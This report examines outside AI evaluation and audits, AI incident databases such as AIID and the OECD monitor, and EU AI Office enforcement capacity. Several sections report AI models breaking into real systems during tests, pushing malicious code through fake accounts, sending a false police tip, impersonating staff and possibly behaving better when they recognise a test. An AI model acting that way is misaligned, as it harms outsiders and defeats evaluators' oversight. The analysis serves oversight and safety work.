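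Preparing for an outside review can itself uncover problems. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model did. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, its staff found a set the search had missed that contained a fourth incident, from January.

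Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). An initial scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. A person spending one minute on each would need about 85 years of full-time work, so using AI was the only realistic option. The search found all four known incidents again and nothing else as serious. That is encouraging, but four cases are too few to estimate what share of incidents the search catches, and Anthropic was relying on one of its own models to find misconduct by others.

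### Tests that wear out

A test that every new model passes is saturated. It shows that a model can do at least a certain amount, but not how much more. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report, Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research are now saturated, and the company is noticeably less sure of its "low" risk rating as a result. METR's staff have the same difficulty. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

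Tests can also fail because models have already seen the answers. According to Epoch AI's page on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of software-repair problems, OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, which can make them look better than they are. Many of the automatic checks that OpenAI audited also rejected correct solutions, which makes models look worse, and the two errors may not cancel out.

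In a brief for policymakers, Stanford HAI recommends asking what a developer claims, what the test measured and whether the result supports the claim. For instance, a high score on a software repair test may be good evidence that a model can fix isolated bugs, but it is much weaker evidence that the model can run a software project for a month.

Replacing worn-out tests gets more expensive as models improve. In MirrorCode, a benchmark from METR and Epoch AI, a model has to recreate a complex program without seeing its source code. METR reports that current models can complete such tasks that would take people weeks. To find out how hard a task is, evaluators often pay skilled people to do it. If three people each try ten one-hour tasks, the work takes 30 hours. If each task takes three weeks, it takes 3,600 hours, or about two years for one person. Evaluators can estimate the difficulty instead,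 but the results are less certain.

### Models that notice they are being tested

AISI ran into a different problem when it tested Mythos 5's hacking skills by asking the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic adds to its general-release models. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to press the developer to accept it.

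When researchers replayed the scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested. AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models noticing the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The two can look identical in the test, but a model with better training should also behave better in ordinary use, while a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test might not. Anthropic acknowledges among the limitations of its risk report that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

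AISI no longer enables internet access by default in its cyber tests. This protects outsiders, but a model may more easily recognise an isolated network as a test, which may make the results less informative.

The number of test runs also affects what an evaluator can detect. If a model misbehaves in one run out of five, roughly the rate AISI saw, an evaluator who runs the test 43 times is almost certain to notice. If it misbehaves in one run out of a thousand, the same 43 runs will miss it about 96% of the time. The evaluator would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A model with millions of users would encounter the same situation far more than 3,000 times.

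### What developers disclose

Outside evaluators could do more if developers published more. The Foundation Model Transparency Index rose from 37 to 58 points in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall may reflect changes to the index, which added criteria in 2025 and scored several companies for the first time. But developers also published little training code. They released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without it and made it fully open for only four.

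Developers are also selective about the test results they publish. Almost all leading developers report results on capability tests, but Stanford HAI finds that few report results on tests of safety, fairness and similar qualities. Once a model is public, an outside team can run many of these tests itself, though this takes time it could have spent on something new. It can't reconstruct the training data, and it can only estimate how much computing power the developer used.

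### Should outside audits be mandatory?

California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). An expert panel in California had already recommended that an independent party evaluate advanced models, LAist reports. Developers currently decide whether to give evaluators access before release, which evaluators to choose and what they may see.

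Developers also overlook faults in their own systems. Anthropic disclosed in its August report that a gap in one of its classifiers, software that screens for dangerous content, went unnoticed at the company for eleven months. An auditor might have missed the gap too, but would have had a reason to look for it.

The common objection that there aren't enough auditors is truer of some kinds of testing than others. According to *California is trying to regulate its AI giants*, California's panel argued that thousands of people are willing to evaluate risks, far more than developers employ or hire. Many of them could usefully attack a public model to find its weaknesses. Far fewer could judge whether a company's monitoring of its own AI agents works, and AI companies would also like to hire most of those people.

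The shortage would be worse if every country required its own audit. If 20 countries each audited the 95 notable models, they would need 1,900 audits a year and about 110 teams. Governments could avoid most of these audits by accepting one another's results and auditing only the models that pose the greatest risks.

Auditors' independence is a harder problem. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, is too close to the company and depends on access that Anthropic can withdraw. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR. That may be right, but excluding everyone with friends at an AI company would leave few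 people who understand the most advanced models.

Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially. But evaluators can depend on a developer in other ways. According to Ottenheimer, METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI's agents on OpenAI's premises, with data that OpenAI had assembled. On the first two visits, the investigators had only 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion, and they received the full set on the third. They also used an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident to help analyze the data, and acknowledged that their methods weren't robust to deception by that model.

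A law could fix some of this by giving auditors a right of access that the company can't revoke, requiring complete records from the start, and funding audits through a levy on developers so that no company pays its own auditor. Gyges's complaint about revocable access is therefore an argument for mandatory audits. A law can't do much about friendships, though auditors could disclose them and developers could be barred from choosing their own auditor.

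Developers also worry, reasonably, about security. In March 2026 attackers stole a METR key for public AI models and spent a large amount of its credits. In May other attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point that METR had accidentally left exposed. METR (2026) believes the attackers reached no sensitive information in either incident, and says it has since spent more on security. But an auditor that holds secrets from several leading developers is a tempting target, and mandatory audits would create more such targets. Auditors could reduce the risk by working on the developer's premises, but that would make them dependent on the developer, which Ottenheimer criticises.

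Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises a more basic objection. An auditor needs a claim to check and an agreed way to check it, but AI companies don't make standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify, and researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on those tests.

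Cotra's objection is a strong argument against a law that requires auditors to certify models as safe. Auditors would have to guess, and the certificate would make their guess look like a measurement. But they can already check narrower claims, such as whether a company ran the tests it said it ran, whether it monitors its internal agents, and whether it left out results that would change the conclusion. Lawmakers could require audits of those claims now, and could also require developers to publish as much of the evidence as they safely can, so that other researchers can develop better methods.

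## How many AI incidents are recorded, and how reliable are the databases?

The AI Incident Database (AIID), which human editors maintain, has 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, according to Stanford HAI. The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, an automated service of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), had 435 for January 2026 alone. Its six-month average was 326 a month. At that rate, it would record about 3,900 a year, about eleven times AIID's total for 2025.

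AIID's count rose by 55% in a year, but that doesn't necessarily mean AI did 55% more harm. Both counts depend on what journalists cover and on how editors or software turn that coverage into entries.

### How the AI Incident Database works

Sean McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database (AIID) in late 2018, and a nonprofit called the Responsible AI Collaborative now runs it. An entry starts with a report, usually a news article but sometimes a lawsuit or a public notice. Anyone can submit a report, and the editors also search for them.

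An editor then decides whether the report describes an incident. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) explains that an allegation of harm to people, property or the environment is enough, so the editors don't wait for a court to rule. Near misses also count, such as when Uber's self-driving cars ran red lights. If a report describes an AI system that could cause harm but hasn't yet, the editors file the report separately as an "issue".

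Next, the editor checks whether the database already covers the event. If it does, the new report is added to the existing entry. Otherwise the event gets a new entry with a number, a title, a date and the names of those involved. In 2024 the database had about four reports per incident.

Some events don't fit this format. Dutch authorities wrongly accused thousands of families of benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Paeth and colleagues point out that it is unclear when that incident began or ended, or whether each family should have its own entry. Sometimes facts are missing because a company never kept the logs or somebody destroyed them, and a law requiring companies to report incidents would not recover those facts.

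Outside experts can add classifications to an entry, such as the type of harm or the technical cause, but this is slow. By 2024 the two main classification schemes covered 214 and 188 of the more than 750 incidents in the database.

### How the OECD monitor works

The OECD monitor uses software to select incidents. According to OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the process begins with Event Registry, a news platform that handles more than 150,000 articles a day and groups articles about the same happening into an "event". The monitor takes the roughly 1,000 events a day that Event Registry tags with AI-related concepts.

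A small language model, GPT-4o mini, reads a summary of each event and discards events that seem irrelevant. A larger model, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The OECD defines an incident as an event that has led to harm, and a hazard as one that plausibly could. The models then classify each article about an event separately, and the event is given the most common classification. For example, an event first classified as an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles describe only a hazard.

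Another model, o3-mini, writes the title, summary, country, severity and other details from three articles in different news outlets. The software then finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and o3-mini decides whether the new event belongs with any of them. The process runs daily and covers events from the previous one to four days. The OECD warns that articles published later are likely to be recorded as a separate event, so a story that stays in the news for weeks can produce several entries.

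OECD's description of its monitor gives the number of incidents and hazards found each day as about 10 in one place and 30 in another. If 10 is right, only 10 of every 1,000 events screened belong in the monitor. Software that wrongly accepted 1% of the other 990 would add about ten false entries a day, as many as the real ones. OECD gives no recall or precision figures for its method, and it doesn't verify the articles.

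The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* lists some odd entries as hazards. Of the 17 newest entries on one day in mid-September 2026, eight were classed as hazards, and seven of those were warnings, proposals or studies. One was a public warning from China's minister of state security. Another was a promise by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down AI development. A second entry from the same day seems to cover the same story.

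January's figure of 435 excludes hazards, so speeches like these don't explain it. But some of the incidents are doubtful too. For example, the monitor counted Iowa's plan for spending a settlement with Meta as an incident, although the alleged harm to children had happened earlier.

The total has also fallen, from about 17,629 when the newest entry was from 14 September to about 17,048 on an OECD page whose newest entry was from 16 September. OECD is reclassifying its entries from before November 2024, which may explain the drop.

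### Why is one count so much larger?

| | AIID | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Source of reports | Submissions and editors' own searches | Automatic news feed |
| Who decides what counts | Human editors | Language models |
| Time from news to entry | Days to years | One to four days |
| Incidents | 362 for 2025 | 326 a month on average |
| Typical error | Missing incidents | Irrelevant or duplicate entries |

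Most of the gap probably comes from the breadth of the search. The monitor checks about 1,000 events a day in several languages, which no small group of editors could do. The gap also appears within a single subject. Researchers who looked for harm to workers found 600 incidents in the OECD monitor and compiled a set of 57 from AIID.

Part of the gap comes from duplicates and from stories that AIID's editors would reject or add to an existing entry. Measuring that part would require matching the two lists entry by entry, which would also allow a rough estimate of how many incidents both lists miss. If AIID had 362 incidents for a year, the monitor had 3,900 and 300 appeared in both, the monitor's list would include 83% of AIID's incidents. If it included the same share of all incidents, the total would be about 4,700. That estimate would still be too low, because both lists rely on the news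 and so omit incidents that journalists never heard about.

Stanford HAI uses AIID as its main source because its records are more reliable and stable, which is a sensible choice for studying individual cases. The OECD monitor is better for noticing a new kind of story within a week, as long as someone reads the articles before acting on them.

### Why the counts don't measure harm

AIID's editors have been adding incidents faster:

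| Period | New incidents in AIID | Per month |
|---|---|---|
| August to October 2025 | 101 | 34 |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | 108 | 36 |
| February to April 2026 | 109 | 36 |
| May to July 2026 | 148 | 49 |
| August to mid-November 2026 | 210 | 60 |

The jump to 148 new incidents partly reflects a closer search of Kosovo's press. Lead editor Daniel Atherton explains in *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) that reports of AI-generated videos around Kosovo's election prompted a closer look at local coverage, and then a search for earlier cases that foreign media had ignored. At least 15 of the 148 incidents are about Kosovo, a country of roughly 1.6 million people.

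The effect on individual categories is larger. AIID's political incidents rose from 16 to 25 from one quarter to the next, but 14 of the 25 came from Kosovo. Without those, the count would have fallen to 11. An analyst who saw only the totals might have reported a surge in political deepfakes. Atherton warns against reading the clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

Incidents also differ enormously in size, though each counts as one. One entry in that batch concerns scammers who used an AI-generated picture of a missing puppy to get money from a couple in Florida. Another concerns Discord's automated moderation, which reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake. A later entry covers a Taiwanese romance scam whose operators allegedly used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people.

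AIID's editors have proposed grouping near-identical cases as "variants" of a known incident. This is practical because a popular chatbot could make the same mistake with thousands of people, and editors could not write an entry for each case. But it also means that the incident count may understate common failures more than rare ones.

Neither database shows how much people use AI. If incidents rise by 55% while use doubles, incidents per use fall by 22%. The OECD site does show incidents as a share of all AI news, and the OECD notes that this share has fallen even as incidents get more media attention. That could be because AI has become safer or because journalists are writing more about stock prices and new products.

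### Reporting lag

An incident can reach a database late because journalists or the database's editors learn of it late. AIID publishes a chart of the delay between an incident and its first report. The editors' delay is visible in their own lists. Of the first 119 dated incidents in the May to July batch, only 41 happened in those three months, while 31 happened earlier in 2026 and 47 happened before 2026.

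A few entries are old. A facial recognition case in Maryland dates from June 2021. A deepfake investment scam in Somerset is dated 1 January 2020, which may mean the editors didn't know the exact day.

Databases keep adding incidents from earlier years, and Stanford HAI cautions that the totals for those years keep changing. Of those 119 incidents, 37 happened in 2025, which would raise Stanford HAI's count of 362 for that year by about a tenth. The most recent year is therefore the least complete, so comparing it with the year before understates growth.

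Some incidents are recorded quickly. A self-driving bus hit a stone wall in the Japanese city of Toyooka on 9 November 2026, and the AI Incident Database had an entry within about a week. The Taiwanese romance scam began in 2022, but its entry didn't appear until mid-November 2026, after prosecutors charged 57 people on 2 September. The bus crash happened in public and the city announced it at once, while fraudsters try to avoid being noticed.

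The OECD monitor is faster, so it can help warn people while a scam is still running, but only once a journalist has written about the scam.

### Language, journalists and money

Stanford HAI notes that AIID's coverage leans towards English-language media and prominent incidents. The editors have tried to correct this. Between February and April 2026, Atherton searched news and fact-checking sites in southeastern Europe and found scams that AIID had missed, including a 2023 case in Croatia that used the footballer Luka Modrić's likeness.

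These searches make the database fairer to small countries but make countries harder to compare. Kosovo now appears to have more political deepfakes than many far larger countries because an editor looked for them there. A country with no entries may have few incidents, or nobody may have searched its press.

Automatic collection reduces the bias but does not remove it. The OECD monitor works in several languages, but the language filter on its website lists only Arabic, English, French and German. It favours articles from outlets that rank highly in their own countries when writing an entry. It could still miss a scam that only a local newspaper covered.

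Atherton told TIME that the rise in incidents partly reflects closer media scrutiny of AI. Journalists cover only some incidents, and people submit only some of those stories to AIID. OECD also acknowledges the limits of its own data. Its *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts coverage into 14 themes and tracks how attention moves between them, which is the right way to use such data.

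A survey by Stanford HAI and the consulting firm McKinsey suggests that many AI incidents never reach the news. The share of surveyed organisations that said they had experienced AI incidents was 8% in both 2024 and 2025. At that rate, 800 out of 10,000 similar organisations would have had at least one incident, more than twice AIID's worldwide total for 2025. Among organisations that had incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30% in 2024 to 50% in 2025. The incidents may have been minor, and executives may use the term "incident" loosely, but few of the incidents can have made the news.

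A lack of money limits what the editors can do about this. In January 2026, *Funding the AIID* (McGregor, 2026) reported that the database had always run on a tight budget and that its hosting costs had just jumped. In November 2025, users downloaded enough data to copy the whole database nearly 80,000 times. The editors had by then annotated more than 5,000 reports by hand.

McGregor doubts that philanthropic grants are suited to routine maintenance and wants sponsorship from companies that sell AI governance and compliance services. Sponsors would get early access to data and direct input into the database's development. This may be the most realistic source of steady money, but it creates a conflict of interest, because companies that sell protection against AI risks benefit when the risks look large. AIID should keep sponsors out of decisions about what counts as an incident.

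### Why companies and governments share so little

Companies could fill many of the gaps, because they see complaints, logs and failures that never reach a journalist. McGregor had hoped that companies and governments would build a shared pool of incident data with AIID, but admits in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) that this hasn't happened after eight years.

Companies have a legal reason to avoid writing incident reports. A person who sues over a defective product has to show harm, and an incident report is a written record of harm that their lawyers may be able to demand in court. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits pending. A company that documents what its chatbot did to a user could be creating evidence for a future lawsuit. Many companies instead collect complaints and bug reports,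 which contain some of the same information without being labeled as records of harm.

Governments have long collected data on security flaws, and companies mostly accept this because it helps them too. Collecting data on harm to consumers is politically harder, because the data can make powerful companies liable and those companies resist. No country has a tradition of a public agency counting injuries from software, as agencies do for toasters and car seats. The EU and California require some reports, but only of the most serious cases. A bill in the US Congress, H.R. 9333, would define the terms and prepare for federal reporting.

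McGregor advises governments to start with AI security incidents and widen the scope later. That is probably the easiest way to get a law passed, but it would leave out a large part of what AIID records, such as a chatbot encouraging a suicidal user or a robotaxi blocking an ambulance, because these incidents don't involve a security breach.

The advice to companies is to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. This could make products safer, but it would also keep the incidents secret from competitors, researchers and the people harmed, which defeats the purpose of a shared database.

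Lawsuits discourage reporting, but they also bring some incidents to light. Several of AIID's entries on chatbots and suicide exist because families sued and made their allegations public. Broad protection from liability might persuade companies to share more, but it could also remove one of the few ways outsiders learn about such cases.

### Incidents that developers find late

A company's own records may contain an incident it hasn't noticed. In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic disclosed this in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), along with other cases in which Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. Fortune (October 2026) reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". The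 tip had been marked as spam, so the police had little reason to investigate it.

An earlier case, one of the four break-ins that Anthropic's models committed during cybersecurity tests, took longer to find. It happened in January 2026, and the company's staff found it in August. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that when Anthropic disclosed the first three, it said a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. People who believe a test is sealed off have no reason to check what the model did outside it.

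Anthropic has since tried to shorten the delay. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects in real time when a model aggressively probes or tries to escape a test environment, or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This should catch a break-in within minutes instead of months. It is less clear whether the classifier would catch a model that has permission to browse and fills in an ordinary web form with false information.

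Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported on the news site Axios on 26 September 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. The figure originated in this exclusive and covers cases under investigation, so it is not a count of confirmed harm.

Counts of specific incidents are much smaller. OpenAI disclosed six more incidents in September, along with a framework for reporting misalignment (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had lost control of its AI in 80 incidents (Linford, 2026, *California takes OpenAI's AI agent testing to court*). The state still has to prove its case. But even if only 1% of 20,000 suspected incidents were real, that would be 200, more than AIID's editors added from May to July.

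Sometimes the target of an incident is the first to notice it. In late October 2026, AI agents tried to exploit Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff during tests by the company Trajectory Labs. Epoch AI published a report in mid-November, and AIID added an entry almost immediately. But Epoch AI's staff study AI for a living, and a small business might have mistaken the same activity for ordinary spam.

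### Can AI classify the incidents?

Classifying incidents by hand is slow, so researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) use a language model to label AIID's incidents by cause, type and severity. The labels appear in the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which policymakers and journalists use to follow trends. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small test of whether models can label incidents as well as people do.

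Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the reports on ten incidents. They classified each one in five ways:

- how severe the harm was, with a separate rating for each of ten types of harm
- which risk level it would have under the EU AI Act
- what caused it, including whether the harm was intentional
- which of seven broad areas of risk it belonged to
- which of 24 narrower areas it belonged to

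Reviewers first classified ten incidents separately, and MIT measured how often they agreed. They then discussed their differences and settled on a joint answer for each incident. Eight models classified the same incidents, and MIT compared the models' answers with the joint ones.

For severity and EU risk level, MIT used a weighted form of kappa, which corrects for lucky agreement. Suppose two reviewers each call 80% of incidents minor and 20% serious, entirely at random. They will still agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If two real reviewers with the same habits agree 84% of the time, they have covered half the distance from 68% to 100%, so their kappa is 0.5. In general:

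kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Weighted kappa penalizes small disagreements less than large ones. In MIT's quadratic form, the penalty is the square of the distance between two ratings, so a disagreement between levels 1 and 4 is penalized nine times as much as one between levels 1 and 2. A negative kappa means that the raters agreed less than expected by chance.

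The two reviewers' severity ratings had a kappa of 0.31, meaning their weighted disagreement was 69% of what chance would produce. That agreement is conventionally rated only "fair". Their agreement on EU risk level was higher, at a "moderate" 0.56. If two informed people who read the same reports differ this much about severity, a chart of severe incidents over time depends heavily on who rated them.

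All eight models beat the human level of agreement on causes, and several reached it on severity and on the seven broad areas. On the 24 narrower areas, the models that fell short missed it by about one incident. But four of the eight (Sonnet 4.6, GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Gemma 3 27B) scored below zero on EU risk level.

MIT then had another of the models, Opus 4.6, read the reasoning behind the wrong answers and propose five clarifications to the instructions. The researchers tested each separately and then together. With the combined instructions, Opus 4.6 matched or beat the human level on all five tasks. It was also the most consistent model, giving the same answer on repeated runs 94% of the time on average, compared with 69% for Haiku 4.5.

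This final result is weaker than it looks, because MIT tested the revised instructions on the same ten incidents it had used to revise them. The revisions would probably improve results on those ten whether or not they helped with other incidents.

Ten incidents are also too few to estimate a model's success rate precisely. If a model gets eight of ten right, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 44% to 97%, so a mediocre model or a nearly perfect one could get that score by chance. With 80 right out of 100, the interval would narrow to about 71% to 87%.

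Choosing the best of several models adds to the problem. Suppose eight models all have a true success rate of 70% and make their mistakes independently. On a test of ten incidents, the chance that at least one of them gets nine or more right is about 73%. That model would look better than the others when it was not. MIT recognises this danger and treats differences of one or two incidents as noise.

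The comparison with people also slightly favors the models. MIT measured how often each model agreed with the reviewers' joint answer, but how often the reviewers agreed with each other. A joint answer that two people have discussed should contain fewer careless mistakes than either person's first attempt, so it is easier to agree with.

MIT calls the study a pilot but concludes that the models are about as accurate as people. That is plausible for causes and broad areas of risk, but ten incidents are too few to establish it. People agree so little about severity that matching their level of agreement proves little. MIT plans a larger study, with some human-reviewed incidents set aside to check the tracker as it changes. No classifier can correct for incidents that AIID never received, and MIT warns that voluntary reporting biases the tracker's data.

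### Have the databases changed anything?

AIID exists to make incidents less likely to recur. McGregor says that AIID helped lay the foundations for the OECD's common framework for reporting incidents, and that this framework led to work on standards at the international bodies ETSI and ISO. *The Guardian* used AIID's analysis to report that deepfake fraud had reached an industrial scale. AIID had more than 400,000 active users in 2025.

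These are signs of influence, but mostly on how people count and discuss incidents. McGregor doesn't name any company that changed a product, or any government that passed a law, because of an entry in the database. Such changes may have happened unannounced, since an engineer who reads about another company's failure and fixes the same fault has no reason to publish the fix, and the company has legal reasons to keep it private.

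When someone did act on an incident, they often did so before AIID recorded it. Toyooka suspended its bus service after the crash, and the Chinese city of Zhuzhou suspended a robotaxi service after a vehicle hit two pedestrians. AIID recorded both incidents, but its entries played no part in either decision.

At least nine of the 148 incidents from May to July involve false citations, invented quotations or other AI errors in legal proceedings, a problem that had been in the news for years. This suggests that a public record alone isn't enough to stop people from repeating an error. It doesn't prove that the database has failed, since nobody knows how many more lawyers would have made the same mistake without the publicity.

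AIID also tried to get developers to respond to the incidents that involved them, but *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), a study of 962 incidents and 4,743 reports, found that the database had recorded very few official responses. The study uses the news reports to examine how companies, governments and others react to AI harm. That is a good use of the data, because journalists usually describe the public reaction better than the technical cause.

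McGregor modeled AIID on aviation, where safety improved because the industry studied its failures. But airlines and regulators did much more than record incidents. In the United States, pilots and mechanics can report mistakes confidentially to a system that NASA runs, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally doesn't punish an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. After an accident, investigators can examine the wreckage and the flight recorders. If they find a dangerous fault, the regulator can order airlines to fix it before the aircraft fly again.

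AIID's editors work from public reports. They can't demand a chatbot's logs or order a repair, and insiders who send them information get no legal protection. Aviation regulators can tell whether flying is becoming safer because they know the number of flights and hours flown, but AI has no equivalent measure of exposure.

Some of this would be hard to copy, because an air crash is obvious and has a time and a place, while a hiring tool can discriminate for years before anyone notices. But uncertainty is not a good reason to give up, since investigators in aviation and cybersecurity also work with incomplete facts, as Paeth and colleagues point out.

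*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) looks to nine safety-critical industries for ideas and notes that nobody has yet introduced AI incident reporting on a wide scale. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, favour combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting. The combination makes sense because the three would catch different incidents. A company can be required to report a serious failure it knows about, an employee can reveal one the company would prefer to hide, and a member of the public may notice harm that the company's monitoring missed.

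## Do regulators have enough staff and power?

Regulators can force a company to act on a danger that others have found, but only if they have the legal powers and enough staff to use them. The European Union has gone furthest in creating a regulator for the most advanced AI models. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, has had the power to demand documents from developers, test their models and fine them. Days before those powers took effect, the unit that would use them had 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

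### The AI Office's staff

In December 2024 the office had about 85 staff, with only about 30 of them working on the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence (Voss, 2024, *Getting serious about AI rules*). Voss, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, wanted the two units that enforce it to have more than 200 people by the end of 2025.

By mid-2026 the European Commission's AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, takes these numbers from a reply to Parliament by Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge. Virkkunen also said that most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds. Stan's figure of 36 and Virkkunen's figure of over 40 probably describe the same unit, counted slightly differently.

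The EU's AI office grew from 85 to 140 staff in eighteen months, or about 39% a year. That would nearly match a workload that doubled every two years if the office had started with enough people, but it started small. In May 2024 the Commission promised that the office would have more than 140 staff when it opened that June, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024), so it reached its planned opening size about two years late.

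The EU AI Office has found specialists especially hard to hire. Its post of lead scientific adviser was still vacant in May 2025 (Euronews, 2025), and the Commission did not announce an appointment until July 2026. According to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, the UK AI Security Institute began with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million, and with more freedom from civil service procedures. At least two of the AI Office's staff moved to the British institute in 2025.

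McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, reported on 31 July that the EU was adding 38 people to the office to monitor AI companies. A few days later, Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026) put the combined staff of the safety and compliance units at 71, with about 40 more posts expected during 2027. The two reports probably describe the same posts, in which case few of the new staff had started work when enforcement began.

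*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports that Pour Demain, a think tank, recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Eight think tanks have since asked the Commission for the same number in an open letter, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). Reaching 160 in four years would take growth of about 45% a year from a starting point of 36 staff, or about 23% a year from 71 if both units are counted. The lower rate is well below the rate at which the whole office has been growing.

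### What the office has to do

The AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025. Their developers must document each model, publish a summary of its training data and have a copyright policy. If a model poses "systemic risks", such as helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping human control, its developer must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The AI Office had no power to enforce these rules for the first year.

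Christoph describes the new powers as a sequence. The office first requests information. If the answers are inadequate, or its scientific panel raises an alert, the office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can demand access to the source code. If it finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can order the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. A developer can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding.

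Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would be more than €9 billion.

The EU's AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and to use its formal powers if those don't resolve its concerns, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Developers of models released before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply.

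Still, the office used its new powers quickly. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after enforcement began (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Mätzler's firm represents model developers, so he is well placed to know. Forkast (2026), a less reliable source that gives the date as 29 August, says the requests went to more than 30 developers. Virkkunen said in speeches that they covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

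The unit's 36 people can read that many replies. If two people spent two weeks on each of 30 replies, the work would occupy the whole unit for a little over three weeks. By the earlier estimate, giving each notable model of 2025 one three-week test would also take all 36 people, leaving no one for other work. Formal investigations would take more staff time, and two investigations with six full-time staff each would occupy a third of the unit.

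Developers release about as many notable models as they did two years ago, so the workload of the EU's AI Office is growing mainly because legislators give it more to do. The "AI Omnibus", a package of amendments to the AI Act adopted in 2026, put the office in charge of AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model, and of systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has already designated ChatGPT a very large search engine. MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reports that the office planned to hire 53 people, partly to enforce these rules centrally, so not every new post adds to its capacity to examine advanced models.

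The office has also opened three channels for tips, one each for public complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build products on someone else's model. A whistleblower may be the only way to learn about a model that a company uses internally. But somebody has to read each message and decide whether to pursue it, and the office can't control how many arrive.

To save effort, the office can give some companies less attention. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed a voluntary code of practice for complying with the Act, while Meta has not. Christoph notes that the Commission has promised signatories more trust and told other companies to expect more requests for information. This is risky because a signature is weak evidence that a company keeps its promises.

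### National authorities and the delay

The AI Office handles general-purpose models, but EU countries are responsible for most products that other companies build with AI. Each country needs a market surveillance authority, which checks products already on sale and can fine companies, and a notifying authority, which approves the organisations that assess high-risk systems before sale. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) describes this division and reports that by March 2026 the Commission's list had a contact point for only eight of the 27 countries.

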